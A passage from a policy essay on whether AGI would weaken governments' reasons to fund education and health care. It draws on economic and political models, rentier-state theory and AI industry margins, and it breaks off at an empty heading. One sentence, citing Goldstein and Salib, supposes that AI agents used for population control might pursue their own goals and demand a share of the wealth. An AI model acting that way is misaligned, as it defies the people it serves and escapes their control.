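Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply by the economist Brian Albrecht, agrees that capital's share could rise a lot but argues that it need not reach 100%. People invest only if the return covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5% a year they want for putting off spending. Capital can grow without limit only if its return stays above that threshold however much capital accumulates. Rapid progress raises the threshold by making old equipment obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a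 year, which puts the threshold for chips at about 35%. If returns eventually fell below the threshold, capital's share might settle at 60 to 80%. Workers would still earn 20 to 40% of a much larger national income, and governments could collect a lot of tax from them.

The objection also applies to Restrepo's model, which assumes unlimited growth in compute without explaining who pays for it. But Economic Forces is wrong to treat labour as worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's example, a bookkeeper whom machines can replace perfectly still earns $40 an hour.

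Poor countries may have more at stake than rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich countries, by importing equipment and methods that made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end under full automation, because a factory without workers could be built anywhere. A poor country's government would then lose one of its best economic reasons to educate people, and might have no AI companies to tax instead.

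### Which skills would keep their price

Average wages could hold up even if education no longer raised people's pay. The economist Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize, starts from this possibility in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI is generally a substitute for human intelligence. If it lowers the extra pay that employers offer for intelligence, people have less reason to pay for their own education. Firms also have less reason to train them because, unlike an AI system, a trained employee can ask for a higher wage. Myerson proposes taxing AI to subsidise education.

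Myerson divides workers into two groups, whose differences became obvious during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home, because they receive digital information, apply what they know and send information back. "Caretakers" had to go out and look after something local. Networkers often had the better jobs, but theirs are the jobs that AI companies can most easily train models to copy. In the nineteenth century, motors replaced physical labour while electrical communication made mental work more useful, and the educated middle class grew. Myerson fears that AI will push people back towards caretaking, and that fewer people will control larger organisations.

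The distinction is useful but doesn't match years of schooling very well, since surgeons and nurses count as caretakers and train for years. Caretakers' pay might also fall if millions of former office workers looked for the same jobs.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a similar split, but sorts people by how their work relates to AI. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators or routine coders, are paid less in absolute terms. Pay rises in line with national output for people who use AI but can't be replaced by it, such as nurses and managers. It rises even more for the engineers and researchers needed to build AI. While the change is under way, the pay gap between the builders and the replaceable workers depends on how productive AI is, not on how many of each there are. If the builders' pay makes up half the cost of producing AI, each doubling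 of AI's productivity quadruples the gap.

Normally, training more engineers makes engineers less scarce and lowers their extra pay. In this model, it doesn't lower their pay relative to that of replaceable workers during the transition, so a government could train a great many and still get its money back. But Jackson and Kanik assume that AI never learns to do the builders' work. That makes their model a poor description of AGI, which by definition could do most of that work too, though it describes a long transition well.

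### How fast organisations change

All these models are more informative about where an economy might end up than about when it would get there. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI takes effect. AI might speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, while clinical trials still took years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to reform such bottlenecks, so they aren't predicting permanent delays. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise compares AI with electricity and the internet.

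Cost can also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people for these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. The study covers only computer vision, and companies can adopt a chatbot far more cheaply than a custom camera system.

A slow transition protects some kinds of public spending better than others. The school place in the earlier example raised lifetime earnings by 400,000. Spread evenly over a 40-year career and taxed at 30%, that brings the state 3,000 a year. The state wouldn't recover the 100,000 cost until the thirty-fourth year, so a delay of twenty years would not be enough. But if a 20,000 operation let someone return to a job paying 50,000 a year, the state would recover the cost in 16 months at the same tax rate.

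### What this implies for schools and health care

In Restrepo's model, education raises a person's pay by the value of the extra compute needed to replace them. If replacing a lawyer took no more compute than replacing a shop assistant, a law degree would no longer raise pay, even if both jobs paid well. The return on health care for people of working age depends instead on their whole wage. If the lawyer and the shop assistant each earned 50,000, treating either of them would still bring a return.

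Applied to public spending, the models imply the following:

| Model | Return on schooling | Return on treating workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Continues, and grows if AI makes educated people more productive | Rises with wages |
| Restrepo, with only compute and labour scarce | Depends on whether education leads to work that takes more compute to copy | Holds up on average, because total wages don't fall |
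| Restrepo, with land or energy also scarce | Could fall sharply | Could fall sharply, because total wages can fall |
| Jackson and Kanik | Falls for replaceable jobs and rises for the rest | Falls for replaceable workers and rises for the rest |
| Myerson | Falls for office careers | Depends on what caretaking jobs pay |
| Trammell and Patel | Uncertain, because a tiny labour share is compatible with high or low wages | Uncertain for the same reason |

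Much health spending, like pensions, goes to retired people, so changes in wages would hardly affect the financial case for it. For people of working age, most of these models imply that a treasury would have reason to change what it funds before it had reason to stop funding it. It might fund fewer accountancy degrees and more nursing courses, and it would still pay for the health care that keeps nurses able to work.

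## Models of why rulers spend on the people they govern

A government may keep a school open even if it loses money on it, because its leaders usually care more about staying in office than about the budget. Political economists have built several models in which entirely selfish rulers still spend on the public. Three of them cover the reasons Drago and Laine rely on: rulers need taxpayers to cooperate, they need supporters, and they fear revolt. All three models predate the debate about AGI, so nobody designed them to give a particular answer about it.

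### Bargaining with taxpayers

Bates and Lien (1985) try to explain the rise of parliaments in Western Europe in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*. They argue that a government short of money may do best by bargaining with the people it wants to tax, because they become more willing to pay if it defers to their wishes on policy. In their account, people with movable assets get the best terms.

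Suppose a king wants to tax a landowner and a wool merchant, who each have an income of 100. A 40% tax on the landowner brings in 40, because the land can't be moved. The same tax on the merchant brings in only 10, because the merchant sends three-quarters of the wool through a foreign port. If the merchant would willingly pay 20 in return for a say over the king's wars, the king gains 10 by agreeing. He doesn't make the landowner the same offer, because he already collects the full 40.

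This is a problem for the intelligence curse argument. Most wages are hard to hide, because employers report them and withhold the tax, and most workers can't easily emigrate. The model therefore explains why merchants got seats in parliament better than why factory workers got the vote. If workers never gained much influence this way, they have little of it to lose when their wages disappear. Bates and Lien present the model as an account of democracy's limitations as well as its origins.

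If AI did most of the work, the government would have to bargain with whoever owned the computing power. The owner can't ship a data centre abroad when taxes rise, because it depends on land, cooling and a connection to the grid. But if chips lose 30% of their value a year, as Trammell and Patel estimate, only about a quarter of the original value is left to tax after four years, and the owner can put the replacements in another country. The owner can also copy the AI model to another country, since it is a file.

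Companies can also move their profits without moving anything else. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how an AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries for using it, leaving little profit in the countries where its customers are. Carvalho expects governments to lose income tax just as demand for welfare payments jumps. Governments would then have to "strike a deal" with AI companies to tax them more heavily, which would give the companies power over what governments pay for. The companies could also threaten to cut off a country's access to AI that its businesses depend on, a much stronger threat than a wool merchant could make.

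A deal on those terms might not include schools. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, points out that twentieth-century businesses benefited from public spending on health and education because they needed healthy, educated workers. AI firms that hire only a small part of the labour force may resist paying for such spending.

Carvalho also considers a future in which many people own the asset, because AGI is cheap to develop and individuals can run it on their own computers. The government would then have to tax millions of households whose main source of income was easy to hide, and by Bates and Lien's reasoning it would have to offer them enough in return to get them to pay. Ordinary people might have more bargaining power than they now get from their wages.

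### The size of the winning coalition

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in 2003, starts from a ruler's supporters. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Under majority rule, it is slightly more than half of the selectorate. In a dictatorship, it may be a few generals and party bosses, even if millions of people nominally take part in elections.

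A leader can reward the coalition with private favours, which only its members receive, or with public goods, which everyone receives. Suppose a budget of 100 can buy either favours or one public good worth 1 to each person. If the coalition has 10 members, each gets 10 from favours, so the leader chooses favours. If it has 1,000 members, each gets only 0.1 from favours but 1 from the public good. The leader switches to the public good once the coalition has more than 100 members, even if the leader cares about nobody outside it.

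A government with ten times the budget could buy ten times as much of either, so the switch would still come at 100. Whether the money comes from wages, oil or AI also makes no difference in this simple version.

Supporters are also cheaper to retain when the coalition is small. Someone who deserts to a challenger can't be sure of a lasting place among the challenger's supporters. With a selectorate of 1,000, the chance of getting a place is 1% if the coalition has 10 members and about 50% if it has 501. Supporters in the smaller coalition will therefore put up with much worse treatment before they desert, and the leader can keep more of the money.

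Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, use a fuller version in which public goods partly pay for themselves, because healthy and well-informed people produce more and so pay more tax. The leader's budget is then:

R + N × t × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

The left side is the government's income. R is "free resources", meaning revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, g. The right side is the government's spending. p is the price of a unit of public goods, W is the size of the winning coalition, and z is the favours each member receives.

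If the public good in the example costs 100 but brings in 60 in tax, its net cost to the leader is 40, and the leader will provide it for any coalition of more than 40 people. If AI removes that revenue, the net cost returns to 100. A leader who needs 70 supporters would then stop providing the public good, while one who needs a million votes would still provide it. Drago and Laine's financial motive therefore fits into selectorate theory, but losing it changes the decision only for governments whose coalitions are already fairly small.

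Under this theory, AI would matter for a democracy mainly if it shrank the winning coalition. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason the theory would stop applying in the far future, since leaders would still need to win elections. A dictatorship is more vulnerable, because its coalition includes many of the commanders and officials whom Drago and Laine expect AI to replace.

### How unearned revenue can shrink the coalition

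Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also explain how the source of a government's money could change the size of the coalition. Every leader would like a smaller one. Democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats and have to spend more of the budget on other people. Supporters usually resist a purge because they don't know who would be removed.

Saddam Hussein got round this by acting without warning. Six days after taking over the Iraqi presidency in July 1979, he called a meeting of the country's leading officials and announced, one by one, the names of 68 alleged plotters. Armed guards removed those who were reluctant to leave, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68. The remaining officials cheered when they realised they had survived.

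The threat of revolt can make such a purge easier. Free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive, but also help them organise against the government. A leader who fears revolt can expand these freedoms to give people less reason to rebel, or restrict them to make organising harder. In the paper's numerical example, revolt is a serious danger when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. With a smaller coalition, people are unhappy but can't organise, and with a larger one, they can organise but are reasonably content. Within that range, the leader restricts freedoms if the coalition has fewer than 494 members and expands them if it has more.

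Restricting freedoms damages the economy, so a government that relies on taxes loses revenue when it does so, while oil money and foreign aid keep arriving. This income also lets a leader who depends on a small coalition keep more money, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to rebel and the leader a stronger reason to repress them. As supporters come to depend more on private favours, they have more to gain from surviving a purge, and they resist one less. Income from AI could have the same effects if the government can collect it without needing a productive population.

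Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report evidence for this from past governments. Under pressure from revolutionary movements, governments with free resources cut public goods and became more likely to turn authoritarian, while governments without them provided more public goods and democratised.

However, the theory predicts the harmful effect only where the coalition is already small and there is a credible threat of revolt. In a democracy with a large coalition, something else would have to shrink the coalition first. The tests also concern public goods that help people organise, such as press freedom and open government. A ruler might close newspapers but keep clinics open, because clinics do much less to help people plan an uprising.

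### Revolt and the promise to keep paying

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known model of revolt, most fully in a 2006 book. As Goldstein and Salib describe it, a rich elite decides how much to tax itself and give to the poor, who can accept this or revolt. A revolt destroys part of the economy, but if the poor win, they decide how to divide what is left. The rich will pay the poor if that costs less than a revolt would.

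A simplified example shows what automation could do:

| | Before automation | After automation | After automation, with revolt nearly hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wages | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Output left after a revolt | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Chance that the revolt succeeds | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| What the poor expect from revolting | 54 | 108 | 6 |
| Payment needed to prevent it | 4 | 98 | 0 |

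Before automation, the poor expect 90% of 60, or 54, from a revolt. They earn 50, so a payment of 4 is enough to prevent one. After automation, their wages are much lower and a successful revolt would win them much more, so the payment needed rises to 98. If their chance of success then falls to 5%, they expect only 6 from a revolt, which is less than their wages, so the rich needn't pay them anything.

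Automation on its own therefore makes the rich pay more. Before automation, the poor would revolt only if their chance of success was above 83%, but afterwards they would revolt if it was above about 8%. For the intelligence curse to follow in this example, AI would also have to make revolt much harder.

But automation also makes repression a better investment. Suppose the rich could spend 50 on cameras and armed drones to cut the chance of a successful revolt from 90% to 5%. Before automation, this would save them a payment of only 4, so it wouldn't be worth doing, but afterwards it would save them 98. So rulers might build up their means of control because their people had become poorer and more dangerous.

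The example assumes that the poor act together, that they care only about the average outcome, and that they get everything if they win and nothing if they lose. Real people would also worry about being killed. The example also assumes that a revolt destroys the same share of an automated economy as of today's. If the owners could disable the machines before losing control and so wipe out 95% of output, the poor would expect only 9 from a revolt with a 90% chance of success. That is less than their wages of 10, so they would again get no payment.

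Acemoglu and Robinson's main point is that the rich can make a promise of future payments believable by giving the poor the vote. Suppose a revolt has a good chance of succeeding only one year in ten, perhaps during a war or a financial crisis. The rich could promise to pay 98 every year, but they would have no reason to keep paying once the danger passed. The poor know this, so they may revolt while they can. If the poor have the vote, the majority will set taxes every year, and taking the vote back would require broad agreement or a coup.

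Under this model, a permanent fall in people's chance of winning a revolt would remove the elite's reason to give them the vote if they don't already have it. People who can already vote could go on taxing the rich after the threat of revolt had gone, unless someone could carry out a coup.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that a ruler in the model cannot buy off only some of the poor. If a revolt depended on a few thousand organisers and the soldiers who might join them, a ruler could pay those people well and still save most of the 98. They also criticise the model for treating the threat of revolt as outside the ruler's control, when rulers can influence it by restricting the press or banning meetings.

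Nobody can confidently predict how AI will change the chance of a successful revolt. Goldstein and Salib accept that it could help states detect plots. But they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that new technology may make very destructive weapons cheap, which would give rulers more to fear from citizens. And if a ruler used AI agents to control the population, those agents might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose, notes a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites gave up power, and puts more weight on their need for soldiers and educated workers.

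### Surveillance and protest

The most direct evidence comes from China. Carvalho cites *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced unrest. The spending also encouraged companies to develop better surveillance tools. In a second paper that year, Beraja and colleagues provided evidence that China was exporting the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

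Boix explains that information is so useful to an autocrat because people under a dictatorship hide their opinions, so the dictator can't tell real supporters from those waiting for a chance to desert. A government that knows who its opponents are can arrest a few organisers before a protest begins, which takes fewer resources than attacking a crowd and is less likely to anger other people. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, many of which could turn the features of passers-by into data.

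Technology can help protesters too, by letting them know that others will come to a demonstration, which makes them more willing to join. In 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond called the internet a "liberation technology" for this reason. But Boix reports little evidence that digital tools have helped opposition movements turn authoritarian states into democracies. More recent research that von Knebel reviews suggests that AI surveillance makes it cheaper for governments to guard against revolt and even peaceful protest.

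These findings are fairly good evidence that surveillance can reduce ordinary protest in a state that already restricts it, but weaker evidence about revolutions. A government that can stop a demonstration in one town might still fall if its army split during a national crisis, and we can't learn how often that would happen from facial recognition in Chinese cities. Boix expects countries with strong courts and an active civil society to limit how their governments use AI, so the effect should be greatest where people already have the least power.

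Surveillance can make a government more responsive in some ways. The Chinese state monitors social media for complaints and adjusts its policies in response. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny said in 2010 that the Russian government used the internet as a kind of focus group. A ruler with this information might repair a town's hospital before anyone protested about it. But the ruler would have no reason to help people whose complaints were unlikely to cause trouble, and could save money by ignoring them.

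### Newer models of AGI and the social contract

Some recent papers model the arrival of AGI directly and draw conclusions about the social contract, meaning what governments and citizens owe each other. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, argues that wages will fall towards zero, economic power will pass to the owners of AGI, and society must renegotiate the contract through measures such as a universal basic income. The paper's equations add little support for these claims.

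In the paper's first model, the wage is βA(K + K<sub>AGI</sub>)<sup>α</sup>L<sup>β−1</sup>. K is ordinary capital, K<sub>AGI</sub> is AGI capital, L is the amount of human labour, A is productivity, and α and β are fixed numbers that measure how much capital and labour contribute to output. Because β is less than one, the wage rises as L falls, although Stiefenhofer concludes that it goes to zero as firms stop employing people. If β is 0.5, cutting human labour to a hundredth of its former level multiplies the wage by ten. The total paid to workers does go to zero, because hardly anyone has a job. Stiefenhofer says firms would dismiss everyone because AGI works without pay, but the formula doesn't explain the dismissals.

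Later in the paper, Stiefenhofer simply assumes that wages fall exponentially as AGI does more of the work. Stiefenhofer measures "human economic power" as people's share of all labour income, and assumes that each unit of AGI labour replaces a unit of human labour, so people's share must be zero when AGI does all the work, whatever happens to wages.

Two months later, Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, introduced a "power shift" index, the share of total income that goes to AGI labour and AGI capital. In the paper's main model, four fixed exponents determine this share. If they are 0.4 for human labour, 0.3 for human-owned capital, 0.2 for AGI labour and 0.1 for AGI capital, the index is 30% however many AI systems there are, and it changes only if the exponents do. Another version makes people and AGI strict complements, so wages hold up as long as people are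 the scarce input.

The parts of these models that deal with wages and power include no ruler, election or revolt, so they can't show how a government would respond to the loss of labour income. Growiec and colleagues use a more careful economic model to compare how different redistribution proposals would affect inequality. Their comparison is useful for choosing a policy, but it doesn't explain why a ruler would want to adopt one.

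### Whether elections are enough

Goldstein and Salib think democracy would largely solve the problem. If AI displaced most workers, a majority of voters would demand redistribution to avoid starving. Even if a single private company owned all the AI, voters could choose a government that seized it or taxed it heavily and shared out the proceeds. This would slow growth, but Goldstein and Salib argue that the arrangement would be stable as long as a small minority produced most of the output. Voters wouldn't need to understand AI policy to vote a government out; they would only have to notice that life was getting worse.

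The argument is strongest for a country that hosts the company and its data centres. Voters elsewhere can't seize an American AI company, and Carvalho expects other governments to have trouble even taxing one. Some of the rich might also avoid tax at home by no longer trading. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars, hires staff or buys much, so the government has few transactions to tax.

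Carvalho's more basic objection is that the right to vote might not survive. European elites shared power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots threatened their safety and factories. They also had an interest in healthy and educated workers. Carvalho fears that AI will remove both reasons, so that elites would have no incentive to provide a basic income and could dismantle public education, health care and pensions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

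Other work supports the idea that political rights depend on leverage. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, argues that universal suffrage became possible once industry relied on semi-skilled workers, whose rising wages made incomes more equal. Boix and Svolik (2009) conclude that political institutions through which dictators share power with their allies last only while the allies can credibly rebel, and that a ruler who becomes much stronger than the allies will stop sharing power.

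Even so, Boix (2021) considers a full breakdown of democracy unlikely in rich countries. He assumes that people accept losing an election if they would lose more by imposing a dictatorship. Inequality makes elections riskier for the rich, because a poor majority will want to tax them more. Economic growth makes the rich more willing to accept losing, because an extra tax hurts them less as they get richer. They also have less to fear from voters if they can move their assets abroad. Boix expects AI to increase inequality, income and the mobility of assets in rich countries, so the effects would partly cancel out.

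von Knebel is less hopeful, partly because of a different view of mobility, and worries that data and computing power may be as hard to move as oil. But mobile assets wouldn't clearly be better for the public. If the owners of AI tolerated elections because voters couldn't tax them, democracy would be safe but short of money.

History also supports Boix, since none of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income per person above $10,000. This is reassuring about inequality and ordinary economic shocks, but less so about AGI, because the rich democracies in that record still depended on their people's work. Von Knebel cites research which found that economic development makes a slide towards autocracy less likely to begin but doesn't help stop it, and that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to slide avoid breaking down.

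Elections could also survive but become less useful to most voters. Boix notes that the richest 0.01% of American households supplied 10 to 15% of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. If AI owners' incomes rose sharply, their influence could grow further. Boix also suggests that people with no prospect of a well-paid job may demand money instead of education and training. A democratic government could then spend as much on its people as before but much less on their schooling.

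Drago and Laine don't say who would try to end elections, but in the models both leaders and the rich can have reason to. In selectorate theory, a leader in office always gains from needing fewer supporters. In the revolt example, the rich have far more to gain from a coup when they are paying the poor 98 than when they are paying them 4. Either would still need soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, so the survival of elections might depend more on whether machines had replaced them than on changes in wages.

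## Whether income from AI would work like income from oil

Nearly all the evidence on governments that can do without their people's work comes from oil states. How far it applies to AI depends on how similar income from AI would be to income from oil.

| | Oil in a rentier state | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the source | Usually the government | Mostly private companies |
| Who pays | Mostly foreigners | Customers at home and abroad |
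| People needed to run it | A tiny part of the labour force | Few inside the AI companies |
| Ease of taxing | High, because barrels are easy to count | Lower, because companies can book profits elsewhere |
| Can it move abroad? | No | Models can, and new chips can go elsewhere |
| Does it run out? | Yes | No, but rivals overtake each model |
| Volatility | Follows the world oil price | Follows demand and the cost of computing power |
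| Effect of competition | Cheap fields keep their cost advantage | Rivals can offer something similar within months |

*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) reported that oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue in the Arab oil states of the time but employed no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force. AI companies may also need few staff. At present, though, they sell much of their output to businesses whose employees use it at work, so their income still depends on many people having jobs.

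Ownership of AI is private but concentrated. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned public sale of shares, an entity belonging to its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and an independent trust will choose most of the board. Millions of savers could therefore own a little of the company without any say in how it deals with governments.

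AI is harder to tax than oil. A government can charge a royalty on every barrel extracted, but AI companies can shift their profits to tax havens, as Carvalho describes.

The income could also be very unstable. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so quarterly growth slowed from 147% to 45%. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the company's commitments at $441 billion, or about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Large fixed costs make profits swing more than sales. If a company has $100 in sales and owes its suppliers a fixed $90, a 10% fall in sales wipes out its profit and the tax on it, while a royalty on sales would fall by only 10%.

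### Beblawi's condition about foreign rents

Goldstein and Salib think a state taxing AI wouldn't be a rentier state. They are answering Kulveit and colleagues, who expect a state that lives on AI profits to have little incentive to give its citizens representation. Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument comes from work such as Beblawi's, whose theory applies only to rents from abroad. An oil state also owns its oil, so it doesn't have to tax anyone to get the money.

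They argue that a state that taxed privately owned AI would still need its citizens' cooperation, because citizens would own the AI. If the owners refused to pay or shut down production, the government would lose revenue, just as it does when workers strike. They think it makes little difference that the tax would fall on capital instead of labour. They also argue that ownership depends partly on tax policy. If the government shared out some of the income from AI, more people could afford to own part of it, and the government would depend on more people.

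They read Beblawi's definition correctly. He writes that "the existence of an internal rent, even substantial, is not sufficient" to make a rentier economy, because domestic rentiers always depend on a productive class in the same country. A landlord can live on rent only if the tenants earn something to pay it with. Rent from abroad, however, can support a country that produces very little.

But this reason assumes that production requires workers, as it did in 1987. If AI and robots ran the farms and factories, a country could have a thriving productive sector in which hardly anyone worked. The country wouldn't be a rentier state by Beblawi's definition, because the rent would be domestic. Yet it would meet another of his conditions, that a small part of society creates the wealth while everyone else only distributes or uses it. The objection is convincing for an economy in which people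 still do most of the work, but much less convincing for one with AGI.

Later writers have counted more kinds of income as rent. A Belfer Center paper on the Middle East (2026) includes land sales, along with oil and gas exports, foreign aid, income from sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and revenue from trade routes such as the Suez Canal. Some of the money from land sales presumably comes from buyers who live in the country.

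Even a country that met all of Beblawi's conditions wouldn't necessarily neglect its people. Beblawi found that public services in the Arab oil states were usually adequate, sometimes excellent, and either free or very cheap. That fits the older rentier theory's prediction of a comfortable but politically weak public.

### Whether owners could strike like workers

The comparison between owners and striking workers is weaker than Goldstein and Salib suggest. A government that arrests strikers still has no one to do their work, whereas one that seizes a data centre and the models on it has most of what it needs to keep running them. It would still need engineers and replacement chips, and investors would probably stop building data centres there, but it could run the models for some time.

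Goldstein and Salib think that voters could easily expropriate a single company that owned all the AI. If so, a ruler who didn't answer to voters might be able to expropriate it too, and would then own AI much as Saudi Arabia owns its oil. Beblawi similarly thought that if a few private people controlled foreign rent, they would either use their wealth to seize political power or lose the rent to the politicians.

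Even if the owners kept their leverage, they might use it only for themselves. Suppose 10,000 people own the AI companies that supply half of a country's tax revenue. A government that needs their cooperation could offer them lower taxes, cheap electricity and protection from foreign rivals, none of which would help the other 50 million people. This reply is less convincing if shares are widely held, although small shareholders would have little leverage because they can't shut down a data centre.

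AI could also run government services, so the state would depend less on its clerks and police officers, as well as on taxpayers. But rulers can keep paying people whose work they don't need. Beblawi describes oil states where most citizens who wanted a government job got one, and many civil servants saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.

Countries that export AI would earn rents from abroad, so they could meet Beblawi's condition directly. The effect would depend on the size of the country. An extra $100 billion a year in tax from foreign customers' payments would add little more than 1% to what governments in the United States now collect, but it would double the revenue of a small country that collects $100 billion. Not every country could rely on rents from abroad, because some country has to pay them.

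### Four patterns of ownership

Goldstein and Salib expect democratic politics to work very differently depending on who owns AI, and they list four possibilities.

AI would most resemble oil if the government owned a single dominant AGI. The AGI could build houses and staff clinics directly, so the government might need neither taxes nor foreign customers. Citizens would then have to rely on their votes, if they had any, to influence the government. Goldstein and Salib point to Norway as a country whose government remains responsive despite controlling a large resource, but Norway also relies on private companies to extract the oil.

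Another possibility is that a handful of companies make similar AGIs and compete fiercely. Most of the benefit would go to customers through low prices. The government would still deal with a few powerful companies, but taxing their small profits wouldn't raise enough to replace the taxes it now collects from workers. It would probably have to keep taxing households, at least on what they spend.

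AI could also become so cheap that many models can do most of the valuable work. Goldstein and Salib expect this to spread ownership widely, which would make the state depend on a broad group of citizens. But owning a model that anyone can copy brings in no income, so people would earn money only if they also owned something scarce, such as chips, land or a business with loyal customers. Cheap models would give ordinary people more leverage only if many of them owned such things, in which case the result would be almost the opposite of an oil state.

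In the strangest case, billions of AI agents could own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power. The government could then get much of its revenue from the agents, and people would matter less to it even though no small group of humans had captured the income. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting the agents' share of the vote so that they can't outvote humans. That might protect people, but it would also leave the main taxpayers with little say, and by Bates and Lien's reasoning they might bargain for more.

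### How cheap substitutes limit profit

An AI company can charge only a little more than the next best alternative, however valuable the work is. Suppose a bookkeeper charges a shop $200 a month. An open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, could do the same job for $10 in running costs. A closed model costs its developer the same to run but makes fewer mistakes, which is worth another $5 to the shop. The developer can therefore charge at most $15 and make $5.

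A 30% tax on the bookkeeper's pay brought the government $60, while a 20% tax on the developer's profit would bring in $1. The government can also tax the $185 the shop saves, either as the shop's profit or, if competition forces the shop to cut its prices, as its customers' spending. AI could therefore replace a large amount of wages without creating a comparably large AI rent.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how quickly such alternatives appear. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several other leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to five months behind when they came out, so the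 gap has stayed short but isn't obviously closing.

Open-weight models lag closed ones by longer in some skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported cybersecurity figures from the research group Epoch AI, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that both open and closed models could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that open models would manage longer tasks about four months after closed models did. In September, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

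A lead of a few months is worth little in bookkeeping, where a model only has to be good enough, but it could be worth a great deal in drug research, financial trading or war, where being slightly ahead can decide who wins. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company could profit from its best model by using it internally instead of selling access, and open-weight competitors would then have less effect on its income.

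So far, competition hasn't destroyed AI companies' margins. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They described the resulting fear that AI models would become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' margins. But developers' margin on running models for paying customers rose from under 20% in 2025 to 50–65% or more in 2026, according to 高's *AI利润格局*, a Chinese news report on research by Barclays. Barclays expected the margin to fall again as competition increased and more computing power became available.

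A large margin isn't all rent, either. An AI company has to keep training new models to stay ahead, while an oil company can pump from a good field for decades. Barclays estimated that developers were spending about 48% of their revenue on training. Subtracting that from a margin of 50 to 65% leaves roughly 2 to 17% of revenue before salaries and other costs. Barclays expected training to fall to 30% of revenue by 2028, so rents could still become large if margins held up.

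### Where the profit might go instead

If AI models became cheap, whoever controlled the scarcest thing needed to run them could collect more of the profit. According to 高, Barclays found that $35 to $40 of every $100 that AI developers earn goes to the big cloud computing companies, which keep $10 to $20 of that as operating profit. The cloud companies in turn buy chips. *一万亿美元砸向AI，真正赚到钱的只有这三类公司* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, put gross margins at 75% for the chip designer Nvidia, 66% for the manufacturer TSMC and 75 to 85% for makers of memory for AI chips. It attributed the memory makers' margins to a temporary shortage.

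The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, divided gross profit differently. On his figures, companies selling AI applications get 40%, specialist clouds that rent out AI chips get 28%, and companies that run models for others get 24%. But he assumed the margin for applications. He also counted profit before subtracting the falling value of the chips, which leaves out much of what chipmakers earn and makes the companies that own the chips look more profitable than they are.

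Chip profits could shrink too if enough factories opened. Profits from energy and land would be harder to compete away. Energy and land are also the part of the AI economy most like oil, because they can't move abroad and a government can easily tax or own them. A country with cheap electricity could charge foreign AI companies to build data centres there, and earn rent without having any AI companies of its own. This income is probably modest for now, since Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5%.

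### Countries without an AI industry

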